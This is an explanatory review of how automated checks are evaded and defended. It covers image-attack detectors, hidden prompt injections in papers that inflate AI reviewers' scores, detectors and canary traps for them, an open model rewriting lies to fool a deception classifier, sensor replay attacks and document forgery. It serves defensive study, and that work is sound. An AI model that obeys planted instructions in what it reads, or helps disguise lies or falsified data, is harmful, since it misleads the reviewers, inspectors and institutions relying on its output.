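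A detector that relies on a classifier's internal features may stop working when the operator replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* adapts the detector to the new classifier. Under four attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the adapted detector's average AUC was 0.877, and it classified 70.8% of images correctly at a fixed threshold. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%, but they may not have been optimized enough to evade the detector. The one-step attack lowered the AUC to 0.836, while a 100-step attack lowered it only to 0.912, even though more steps should help an attacker. The researchers weighted the two aims equally throughout, so the longer attack may have kept increasing the classifier's loss after the label had already changed, at the expense of evading the detector.

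Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) run a more demanding test in a second paper, *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images altered to fool both networks. During training, "signatures", patterns of internal activity typical of each class, help make these images look normal inside the classifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label.

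With the threshold set to reject about 5% of ordinary images, the verifier still missed 51% to 57% of successful attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel, depending on the dataset. It missed 38% of successful attacks limited by L2 size on one dataset and about 95% on the other two, but those attacks were allowed six times the L2 size used on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the verifier had trained only on per-pixel attacks. Four simpler detectors missed 97% to 100% of per-pixel attacks when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly. Training on attacks aimed at the verifier accounted for most of its advantage over them. The signatures made detection slightly worse, although they improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

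This is the most convincing of the four tests, partly because the results are modest. Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that altered images stayed within the limits and that at least 96.4% of attacks fooled the classifier. By Tramèr's calculation, the system is roughly 30% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which implies no breakthrough. But the best adversarially trained classifier reaches 75% at the same limit without a detector, and is about as accurate on ordinary images. The comparison is rough because that classifier is probably much larger and had more training data. The verifier may still suit an operator who cannot replace an existing classifier.

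All four sets of results come from the teams that built the detectors. Given what happened to earlier defences in 2017 and 2020, it is safest to treat these results as upper limits on performance until outsiders have tried stronger attacks. The code for USAD, GeoDetect and signature-guided training is public, which makes such attacks easier to test.

### The case for imperfect detectors

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. It may force him to change the image more visibly, learn more about the system or make more attempts.

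Some detectors in the 2017 study forced the attacker to change images more, and on handwritten digits the changes were sometimes visible. But none of the ten detectors forced visible changes to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Keeping the detector secret also gave little protection in that study. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on different images of the same kind, and 98% of the images that fooled the copy also fooled the original. The changes were only 4% larger than those needed to attack an unprotected model in the same way. Against another detector, 5% of the training data was enough. However, Carlini and Wagner knew the type of detector and had similar images. An outsider may have neither, although a nuclear operator could get similar images by photographing its own storage hall.

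A better argument for detectors is that an attacker may have to evade them repeatedly, just as hiding a road sign from a car with memory means fooling it over many frames. If 57% of altered images pass a detector and the outcomes are independent, five in a row will pass only about 6% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the detector can largely avoid this problem by testing images in private and submitting only those that pass. Operators therefore have good reason to withhold scores, limit queries and use stateful detection.

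A detector may also stop attackers who don't know it is there. That is a reasonable purpose, as long as the developer describes the results as protection against uninformed attackers.

### What a credible test must report

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set out several of these requirements, and the others follow from the failures above. A test should report:

- what the attacker knows, how much he may change an image and under which measure, with a check that every altered image stayed within the limit;
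- the results of attacking the finished detector directly, with several penalties and weights;
- how often the altered images fooled the classifier, and whether extra steps or knowledge ever made the attack weaker, which would suggest that the attack was faulty;
- the result of the best attack on each image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends, because two attacks that each succeed on a different half of the images together succeed on all of them;
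- the detection rate at a stated, low false-positive rate, along with the classifier's ordinary error rate, so that readers can apply Tramèr's check;
- results on images more varied than handwritten digits, and on attacks that the developer did not use in training;
- who carried out the attacks, and where others can get the code and trained models to try their own.

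## How are documents written to mislead software that scores them, and how is that caught?

Prompt injection, in which a language model treats part of a document as an instruction, is possible because the model receives its instructions and the document together. Suppose a conference asks a model to rate a paper from 1 to 10 and list its weaknesses. The software joins this request and the paper's text into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then writes its review one token at a time, and everything in the sequence can affect each token, including any request that the author has slipped into the paper.

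Developers insert markers to show where the operator's request ends and the document begins, and they train models to give the operator priority. But a model learns this priority from examples, so it is a tendency rather than a fixed rule. Training a model to respond to requests in many wordings also makes it likely to respond to one in the middle of a paper. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that injected text is more effective when it imitates a particular model's markers.

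### Text that only the software reads

An editor who noticed a sentence asking for a high rating would probably reject the paper, so authors who add one hide it. A PDF stores characters along with their font, size, colour and position. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page a person sees, but much review software extracts only the characters. White text on a white page therefore reaches the model in the same form as the rest of the paper.

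*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes other ways to hide text, such as making it tiny, covering it with an image, placing it outside the visible page or using a font that displays blank shapes. Murray compares the resulting document to an adversarial image, because it looks unchanged to a person but software may process it very differently. Such a document is much easier to make than an adversarial image, since its author needs no gradients or substitute model.

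In March 2023, researchers showed that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Later that year, journalists reported that job applicants were adding white text to their CVs to influence screening software.

### The preprints of July 2025

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints (manuscripts not yet peer reviewed) on the research platform arXiv. The instructions told AI tools to give the papers good reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China.

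Lin searched for similar phrases and found them in 18 preprints. Ten contained only an instruction to write a positive review, three contained only an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three outlined the whole review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Lin found none on four other preprint platforms, but he regards 18 as a lower bound. An author could hide an instruction in the copy submitted to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

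The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn, according to The Decoder. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans, iAfrica reported. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes an author who began hiding instructions after receiving a review that appeared to be AI-written. That reviewer recommended rejection and did not respond to follow-ups, and the editors did not appoint a replacement. The other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance.

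Lin rejects the argument that the instructions were traps. An author who only wanted to expose AI use could ask for something that didn't benefit them, such as a review of a different paper. Lin's 18 examples all favoured the author, though Murray found one preprint that asked only for a telltale phrase and told the model not to change its review otherwise. Lin called the practice "research misconduct" in his first version but a "questionable research practice" in the published one, partly to avoid assuming that every author meant to deceive.

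ICML, a large machine learning conference, said in a 2025 statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that hiding an instruction in a paper to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models. The organisers compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one. They allowed hidden instructions meant to detect AI use. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* states that papers can be rejected without review for breaking its rules, and that organisers may give offenders' names to other conferences and journals on request.

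Publishers' rules on using AI for peer review vary widely. Lin reports that Elsevier bans it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed it under certain conditions and 22% gave no guidance. The AAAI conference adds an official AI review, without a score, to the human reviews of every paper.

### How much can a hidden instruction raise a rating?

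Some of the instructions in the preprints may have had no effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them, a hidden instruction not to list weaknesses, and the model still listed them. The model rated the paper very highly both with and without the instruction. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, ran a larger test on 100 random submissions to ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference. They took an instruction from each of Lin's four categories and added it in tiny white text at the bottom of the last page. Software extracted the text, and five models rated each paper three times on a scale of 1 to 10. In a second attack, a language model rewrote the instruction up to three times, using the previous review as feedback. The table gives the average ratings,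 and human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

| Model | No hidden text | Most effective fixed instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |

The effect depended on the model and the wording. A blunt request for a positive review hardly changed the ratings from Gemini or GPT-5. For most of the models, the most effective instruction combined that request with a recommendation to accept. The combination had little effect on GPT-5, but its ratings rose by 1.24 points when the hidden text resembled genuine reviewing guidelines. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had learned in training to recognise overt commands. If so, a model that passes a test with well-known injections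 may still follow a less obvious one.

The figures for rewritten instructions are somewhat too high because the researchers recorded the best rating from any round. A model's ratings vary from run to run, so taking the best of several would raise the average even if the rewriting had no effect. The figures for fixed instructions do not have this problem and are large enough to be worrying. With the combined instruction, DeepSeek-Chat raised its ratings of 96% of the papers by at least two points.

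An author usually doesn't know which model a reviewer will use, but this may not matter much. Instructions that the researchers developed on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's ratings by 2.72 points and Gemini's by about 2. Instructions developed on DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's ratings by only 0.15 points, so an author would do better to develop instructions on the more resistant model.

In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbots that reviewers are likely to use. In 5,600 experiments, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of the paper had more effect, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that position made almost no difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro. This may be because chatbots process long files differently from the software Zhou and colleagues used.

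In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models. They took 100 ICLR 2025 papers and inserted sentences telling the reviewer to ignore weaknesses and raise the score. Across five models, the average rating rose from 5.72 to 7.33. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking raised its average rating from 4.23 to 8.49, while DeepReviewer-14B, which was trained specifically to review papers, raised its average only from 5.38 to 5.69.

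### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A tool can detect hidden text by comparing what software extracts from a document with what a person would see. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches the extracted text for passages similar in meaning to known injections. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should appear as an image and reads it with optical character recognition (OCR). If words from the passage are missing from the image, the tool reports them as hidden. A text search alone would also flag papers that openly quote injections, such as Murray's own.

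PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents he had collected, mostly CVs and preprints. It raised no alarm on six documents where the instructions were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, it flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average on a laptop.

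These results apply mainly to injections with familiar wording. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, and PhantomLint looks for similar ones. An author who worded the instruction differently might get past this phrase search, and the tool would then never compare the passage with the page. Checking every passage would close this gap, but it would take longer and turn more OCR mistakes into false alarms. In the ICML test, PhantomLint found no hidden instructions, although the organisers had reported some in accepted papers. Authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

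An operator could also give the model images of the pages instead of extracted text. Zhou and colleagues note that their white text would not show in such images. But injections in visible text would remain, and very faint text might still get through. Murray found that his OCR software could read almost-white letters that people cannot see, so he had to blur low-contrast areas before running it.

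### Removing suspect passages before scoring

Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Chat, the reviewing model, to check each paper for injected instructions and then rate it. The check detected 99 of 100 simple injections, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 that the papers had received without hidden text.

Individual scores still had large errors in both directions that the average doesn't show. Twenty-five papers scored more than 1.5 points above their original rating, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it. The researchers therefore separated detection from rating. The model looked for injections in one call, the software deleted any the model found, and a second call rated the cleaned paper. This version detected 97% of the injections. Only three papers were still more than 1.5 points too high, and none were too low by that much.

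They then ran an adaptive attack on the combined check by asking a model to write, for each paper, an instruction that would escape detection. The check caught only 24 of 100. The average rating rose to 8.11, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points above their original rating, including nine that received a perfect 10 without being detected. But the instructions written to escape detection raised ratings much less than those in the undefended test.

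Zhou and colleagues did not report an adaptive test of the separate version, which had done better against simple injections. Their main results also don't show how often either version flagged honest papers. At a conference with 25,000 submissions, a false-alarm rate of 1% would cast suspicion on about 250 honest papers.

### Training the reviewer against an attacker

A developer who can retrain the reviewing model may be able to make it ignore injections. SafeReview does this by training an attacker and a reviewer together, much as adversarial training does for images. The attacker is a small language model that writes 8 to 12 sentences to insert into a paper. Its reward for injected text t in paper p is the change in rating:

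reward = rating(p with t) − rating(p)

The attacker writes eight versions for each paper, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The reviewer, DeepReviewer-14B, is then given the altered paper and learns to prefer the review it wrote for the original over the one it wrote for the altered version. The attacker next trains against the improved reviewer, and the cycle repeats.

Xin and colleagues trained the models on 500 papers from NeurIPS 2024, another large machine learning conference, and tested them on 1,286 papers from ICLR 2024. They counted a paper as wrongly accepted if the model would have accepted it but the conference had rejected it, and as wrongly rejected in the opposite case.

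| Reviewer | Rejected papers wrongly accepted | Accepted papers wrongly rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 30.1% | 45.9% | 63.7% |
| Original, under attack | 48.3% | 25.9% | 60.1% |
| One round of training, under attack | 40.5% | 37.5% | 60.6% |
| SafeReview, under attack | 38.2% | 33.7% | 62.1% |

SafeReview cut wrong acceptances by about 10 percentage points but increased wrong rejections by about 8, so the share of correct decisions rose by only 2 points. Its ranking of the papers also moved closer to the human ranking, which suggests it did more than make the reviewer stricter, though the correlation only rose from 0.354 to 0.409 and is still fairly weak. On papers without injections, SafeReview made slightly fewer wrong acceptances than the original model and considerably fewer wrong rejections.

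Against a larger attacker, SafeReview still wrongly accepted 45.3% of the rejected papers. It is also unclear whether the attackers in the final tests had trained against the finished reviewer, which gets the last update in the training cycle. If they had not, a new attacker trained against it might do better.

Xin and colleagues also tested a standing instruction to ignore injections, but 43.6% of the papers that should have been rejected were still accepted. PromptGuard 2, a separate detector, reduced this to 10.6%, but only by rejecting 88.1% of the papers that deserved acceptance, which would make it useless to a conference.

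Operators often cannot retrain a commercial model in this way when they use it through an online service, and these models were also vulnerable. In a test on 300 papers, the attacker trained on DeepReviewer raised the rate of wrong acceptances from 19.9% to 84.1% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and from 32.7% to 51.6% for GPT-5.4.

Unusually similar ratings may reveal an attack. DeepReviewer simulates four reviewers, whose ratings normally differ. For 140 attacked papers on which SafeReview later succeeded, the standard deviation of the four ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.09. The simulated reviewers nearly always gave a 6, the lowest rating that leads to acceptance. Operators could look for this pattern, although an attacker who knew about the check could try to make the ratings vary more.

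### Hidden instructions that catch reviewers

Conference organisers can use the same weakness to catch reviewers who break the rules on AI use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML did this in 2026. Reviewers were under one of two policies, one that banned language models entirely and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

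They then chose two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling language models to include both in the review. A reviewer who wrote without AI would be very unlikely to use both by chance. For example, if a review contained five phrases from the list, the probability that both chosen phrases were among them would be about (5/170,000)², or less than one in a billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the instruction.

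The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the rules, written by 506 reviewers. ICML requires some authors to review other submissions in return for having their own considered, and 398 of the 506 were in this group. ICML rejected the 497 papers submitted by those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

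The 795 reviews were about 1% of all the conference's reviews. That total includes reviews written under the permissive policy, so the rate among reviewers subject to the ban must have been higher. The method missed some cases because models did not always follow the hidden instruction. In tests before the submission deadline, most did so more than 80% of the time. The method was public for nearly the whole review period, and a reviewer could avoid it by removing the instruction or rewriting the output. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only the most careless users, who copy a model's review directly.

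NeurIPS also added hidden instructions in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The phrases meant to reveal chatbot use included "The claims of the paper", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). An honest reviewer could easily write those words, so the phrase alone would be weak evidence of a violation. The organisers told The Transmitter that discussing the method in detail would make it less effective.

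Several reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that peer review depends on. He had found an instruction after converting a paper to Word, assumed that the authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding another instruction in a second paper, and warned that other reviewers might make the same mistake. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help reviewers who never ask.

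Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. She thought the method blamed reviewers too much and would not solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from a chatbot.

These traps could also stop working as models improve. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would ignore the organisers' instructions as well as those from dishonest authors. A reviewer could also find and remove the trap with a tool such as PhantomLint.

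### Deception without hidden text

An author can also influence an automated reviewer through the visible wording of the paper. Xin and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which purely stylistic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores. Zhou and colleagues describe how authors can disclose limitations of their own choosing, which the model then repeats as its criticisms. Journals want clear prose and candour about limitations, so no sharp line separates this kind of manipulation from good writing. Comparing the page with the extracted text doesn't detect either method, because the two match.

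Rewording can also change whether software judges an account honest. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and a language model could fool a lie-detection classifier. The classifier had learned to distinguish true from invented accounts of everyday events, and was right 78% of the time on new ones. The researchers used only accounts that the classifier had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence.

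The attackers were people recruited online and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Each received one account at a time and had to rewrite it so that a lie seemed true or a truth seemed false, keeping its meaning and roughly its length. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each. After exclusions, 223 attacks by people and 278 by the model remained.

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
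|---|---|---|
| Make a lie read as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were about equally good at making truths read as lies and lies read as truths, apparently because they changed the text in opposite directions for the two tasks. To make a truth read as a lie, they cut sensory detail and added words about thinking. This fits a theory that memories of real events contain more sensory detail than invented stories. Llama 3.3 added sensory detail and cut words about thinking whatever its goal, so its versions nearly always read as true. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that its training to be helpful and honest may have left it with a poor grasp of how lies are worded.

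Someone lying to an insurer or a border officer would need only the task the model did best, and might not even have to mention lying. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase the accounts once, 35.4% of the lies passed as true. When they told it to make the accounts sound true, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. Asking for deception helped, but ordinary rewording accounted for much of the effect. Some of the effect may also come from choosing accounts on which the classifier was especially confident, since its confidence would tend to fall after almost any change.

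The classifier's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after the human attacks and to 0.77 after the model's. Pfründer and colleagues conclude from the attacks' success rates that the classifier is clearly vulnerable, although they note that both AUCs are still better than guessing, which makes it look somewhat robust. The AUC may have stayed fairly high after the model's attacks partly because attackers stopped as soon as the label changed. Many rewritten lies may then have ended up just past the threshold and still scored as less truthful than real accounts. A stricter threshold would catch some of them, but an attacker who kept rewriting could probably get past that too.

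The experiment tested one classifier on short accounts of everyday life, so the percentages may not carry over to police statements or insurance claims. The 90.6% also depended on feedback that a real liar would seldom get. But the paraphrasing result required no feedback, so a lie detector's accuracy on original statements is weak evidence of how it will perform once people routinely rewrite their statements with a language model. Anyone planning to use such a classifier should test it on paraphrased statements first.

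## How is fabricated data made to pass automated checks, and what exposes it?

The detectors described earlier look for traces of alteration in an image. A fabricated item may have none, because there was no genuine original to alter. For example, a plant operator may submit last week's sensor readings as today's, or an insurance customer may generate a photograph of damage that never happened. The best-known nuclear case is Stuxnet, malicious software that analysts discovered in 2010. It interfered with centrifuges while sending recordings of normal operation to the monitoring system (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025, *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*).

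### Replaying a normal record

An anomaly detector learns from past data what normal operation looks like and scores new data by how far it departs from that pattern. A replayed recording of normal operation therefore passes. If a set of readings scored 0.03 last week, below a threshold of 0.15, the same readings will score 0.03 when someone replays them today. A more accurate detector would not help, because it would receive the same numbers in both cases. Only the date is false, so exposing the replay requires something that ties the readings to the present.

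Replay also takes little expertise, because an attacker with network access needs only a recording and a way to send it later, not a model of the plant. Inventing readings is harder because they have to look plausible, but an attacker can start from the true values and move away from them slowly. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) includes this gradual drift among 12 attack scenarios for testing detectors on a reactor test loop.

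Software can detect a short recording played in a loop by searching for identical stretches, because the random noise in real readings almost never repeats exactly. The attacker can avoid this by making a longer recording. A stronger countermeasure, which Mo and Sinopoli studied in 2009, is to add small random changes to a control signal. Real readings respond to these changes, so a recording can be exposed because it contains the response to earlier ones. Vasili and colleagues note that the early studies relied on simplified linear models and synthetic data. The method is also better suited to defending a plant against outsiders than to nuclear safeguards, where the operator under suspicion runs the controls.

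### A test on a research reactor

Vasili and colleagues tested replay detection with data from PUR-1, Purdue University's small research reactor. In their scenario, an attacker hides an emergency shutdown, during which control rods drop into the core and the power falls within seconds. The researchers took 20 seconds of readings from steady operation before the shutdown and repeated them five times, so the reactor seemed to stay at power for another 100 seconds.

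Their detector used nine of the more than 2,000 signals that the reactor records. It was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because the researchers trained it only on normal operation, it should rebuild familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average error over the previous ten seconds:

score = average of |x − x̂|

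Here x is a reading, scaled to between 0 and 1, and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of it. The table shows the share of seconds that the detector classified correctly at different thresholds.

| Threshold | No replay | One signal replayed | Two signals replayed | Six signals replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
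| 0.20 | 98% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

These percentages overstate the detector's performance because only 100 of the roughly 800 seconds in each record were false, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 87%. With one replayed signal, the detector did no better than that at the two highest thresholds. At a threshold of 0.15 it worked well, but it still flagged 3% of normal seconds, or nearly two minutes of every hour. The network's errors tend to rise when the reactor starts up or shuts down, so these false alarms probably cluster when operators are busiest.

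A second step measured how much each signal contributed to the error by replacing the signal with the values expected during a shutdown. This correctly identified the false signals for at least 95% of the replay. But the method requires knowing that a shutdown is under way, which the attacker wants to hide.

The detector could succeed because the researchers never falsified three of the nine signals, which showed whether each control rod was moving in, moving out or staying still. During the shutdown, these three showed rods moving in while the replayed signals showed steady power, a combination absent from the normal operating data used to train the network. If the attacker had replayed all nine signals, the detector would have received a genuine record of steady operation, whose only flaw might have been small jumps where the recording restarted.

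### Making false readings agree

Comparing signals works only if the attacker doesn't control all of them. Suppose a tank at a nuclear plant holds 10,000 kg of solution, and someone secretly drains 60 kg a minute while replaying an old reading from the level gauge. The gauge shows a constant level, and a scale belonging to the inspectors shows the weight falling. Either reading could be normal on its own, since the operator might be emptying the tank, but they can't both be right.

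The mismatch is detectable only if it is larger than the instruments' errors. If the comparison is accurate to 0.5%, or 50 kg, someone could take 40 kg without causing a clear discrepancy. Adding up the differences over many batches may expose repeated small thefts, but not if the instruments have a constant bias about as large as the thefts.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested how many sensors an attacker has to control, using data from water distribution systems and detectors that, like Purdue's, reconstruct normal readings. Replay failed to hide an attack, and even raised more alarms, unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the measurements, which is 78 sensors in a system with 82.

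An attacker who understood how the readings depend on one another needed to alter far fewer sensors. When Erba and colleagues changed the readings from 4 of the 82 sensors, the detector flagged 12% of attack readings, down from 68%. One version of the attack used full knowledge of the detector. The other used an autoencoder that turned abnormal readings into normal-looking ones, without knowing the detector's parameters or sending it test inputs, which might have set off an alarm. Both worked in milliseconds, fast enough to use on a running plant.

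Purdue tested the reactor's detector only against simple replays, so the test does not show how it would perform against an attacker of this kind. The water system results suggest that the detector could do much worse, although those attackers could sometimes choose the most useful sensors to control.

Grimes and colleagues studied the same problem for nuclear safeguards at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Using several types of data from a nuclear facility, they first developed an algorithm to detect signs of particular operations, then used machine learning to assess how hard it would be for an operator to hide those signs with false readings. They assumed that some of the instruments were authenticated, meaning that inspectors could confirm where the data came from, so the operator would have to invent readings that fit the ones he could not change. The difficulty presumably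 depends on which instruments inspectors authenticate. For example, an authenticated thermometer in the cooling water limits what the operator can claim about the reactor's power, but one in an office does not.

Other PNNL work deals with diversion (the secret removal of nuclear material) rather than false data. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues explain in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (2021) that detecting diversion at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel, often requires laboratory analysis of many samples. PNNL's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022) describes a model that searches a simulated plant's process data for signs of diversion. The results were encouraging, but Benjamin Wilson, a former IAEA inspector who worked on the model, thought it unlikely that anyone would use the approach soon.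 Such a model would also need trustworthy process data.

Inspectors can gain more from combining different types of records than from adding sensors of the same type. At a Los Alamos facility used to train inspectors, *Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards* found that combined data streams identified the facility's activities more accurately than any single stream. But the IAEA often lacks independent records to compare. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Data Analytics Methods for Verifying Nuclear Facility Operations*, the agency has few tools for verifying operators' declarations about powerful research reactors with attached radiochemical facilities, which are a major route for diverting plutonium.

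An attacker who falsifies only the signals a detector uses leaves contradictions in the signals it ignores. These can expose the fabrication later if someone has stored the ignored signals and has a reason to check them. Argonne's researchers, for example, selected 214 sensors and settings from 11,899 data points, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025).

### Receipts, statements and photographs

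Software that extracts the amount from a receipt may not check whether the receipt is genuine. *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection* (2023) shows that when someone erases or adds text in a document image, text-recognition software outputs the altered text, even if mismatched fonts make the edit obvious to a person. More accurate text recognition would not help, because the software is already reading the altered text correctly. The paper concludes that detecting forgeries requires a separate function.

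An image generator can fabricate an entire photograph. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of legal evidence, used GPT-4o to describe authentic evidence photographs in enough detail to recreate them, then used six image generators to make new pictures from the descriptions. Nothing in these pictures comes from the authentic files, so they contain no edited region for a detection tool to find.

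Documents with a fixed official design are harder to generate. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested publicly available generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana. They imitated the general look of identity documents but not the structural details that forensic examiners check. Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries good enough to pass a forensic examination. However, many online identity checks use only an uploaded photograph, which may not show those details clearly.

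Forgers can avoid the problem by editing a genuine file. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a tool that rewrites selected text inside a PDF while keeping its fonts and layout. The agents turned 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar documents into 134 forgeries in the names of three fictitious loan applicants. They changed names, addresses and identification numbers, but not dates, balances or payments. Three people experienced in reviewing loan documents each checked one applicant's files without being told that any were false.

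Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) gave a reason that pointed to an actual edit, and all 14 reasons involved mismatched identification numbers. The reviewers also complained about cropped text and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features.

| Mismatched numbers in the file | Judgements | Judgements that identified an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file itself | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
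| Only between this file and others | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

In principle, software that compared numbers across the whole application could have flagged 101 of these 132 files. In practice it would probably flag fewer, because the researchers had the originals to help them find mismatches, or raise false alarms, because honest applicants may have several accounts. The researchers' editing process created the mismatches, and they knowingly left them in the files. A more careful forger would remove them, and the lender would then have to ask the bank or employer directly.

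Ren and colleagues' study comes from Scam.ai, a company that sells forgery detection. It had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so the 10.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often lenders catch forgeries. The figure also doesn't measure how many forged statements lenders receive.

### Traces of generation

Generated images can contain unnatural textures or other small flaws that a trained detector recognises. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 have cleaner textures and fewer flaws than those from earlier generators, so detectors that rely on these flaws are less reliable. The paper's own detector, DeFakerOne, was 95.77% accurate on a set of GPT-Image-2 images. It did less well on tampered documents, averaging 78.7, compared with 67.4 for the best of three specialised detectors. On tampered receipts, that specialised detector scored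 92.1 and DeFakerOne 81.7.

False alarms would still be a problem if generated photographs were rare. If 1% of the photographs an insurer receives are generated, and DeFakerOne is wrong equally often on real and generated pictures, fewer than one in five of its alarms would be correct. An insurer that rejected every flagged claim would mostly reject honest customers.

Image generators also make it easy to try repeatedly. If each generated image had an independent 4.23% chance of passing, someone who made 50 would have an 88% chance that at least one passed. But they would not know which one to submit without the detector or a good copy of it.

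A clear trace is evidence that software made or edited part of a picture, but not necessarily of fraud, since a customer may have brightened a dark photograph. Finding no trace is weak evidence that a picture is genuine, especially if the generator is newer than the detector.

### Signatures and seals

Authentication starts when a device makes the record. A camera can hold a secret key inside a protected case and use it to digitally sign a short fingerprint of each image file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which no longer matches if even one pixel changes. For an inspectorate, this solves most of the problem of altered image files.

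Signing only the image does not prevent replay, because an old image still has a valid signature. The camera also has to sign the time and a serial number that increases with each image. The inspector can then detect a replay, because a number such as 5,001 would arrive twice. If image 5,002 never arrives, something is also wrong, but it may just be a fault.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this file. But the key may no longer be secret, the device may be pointing at the wrong object, or the scene may be staged. For example, someone could hold a photograph in front of the lens or place a radioactive source beside a detector. Inspectors therefore also have to protect the instrument and control its surroundings.

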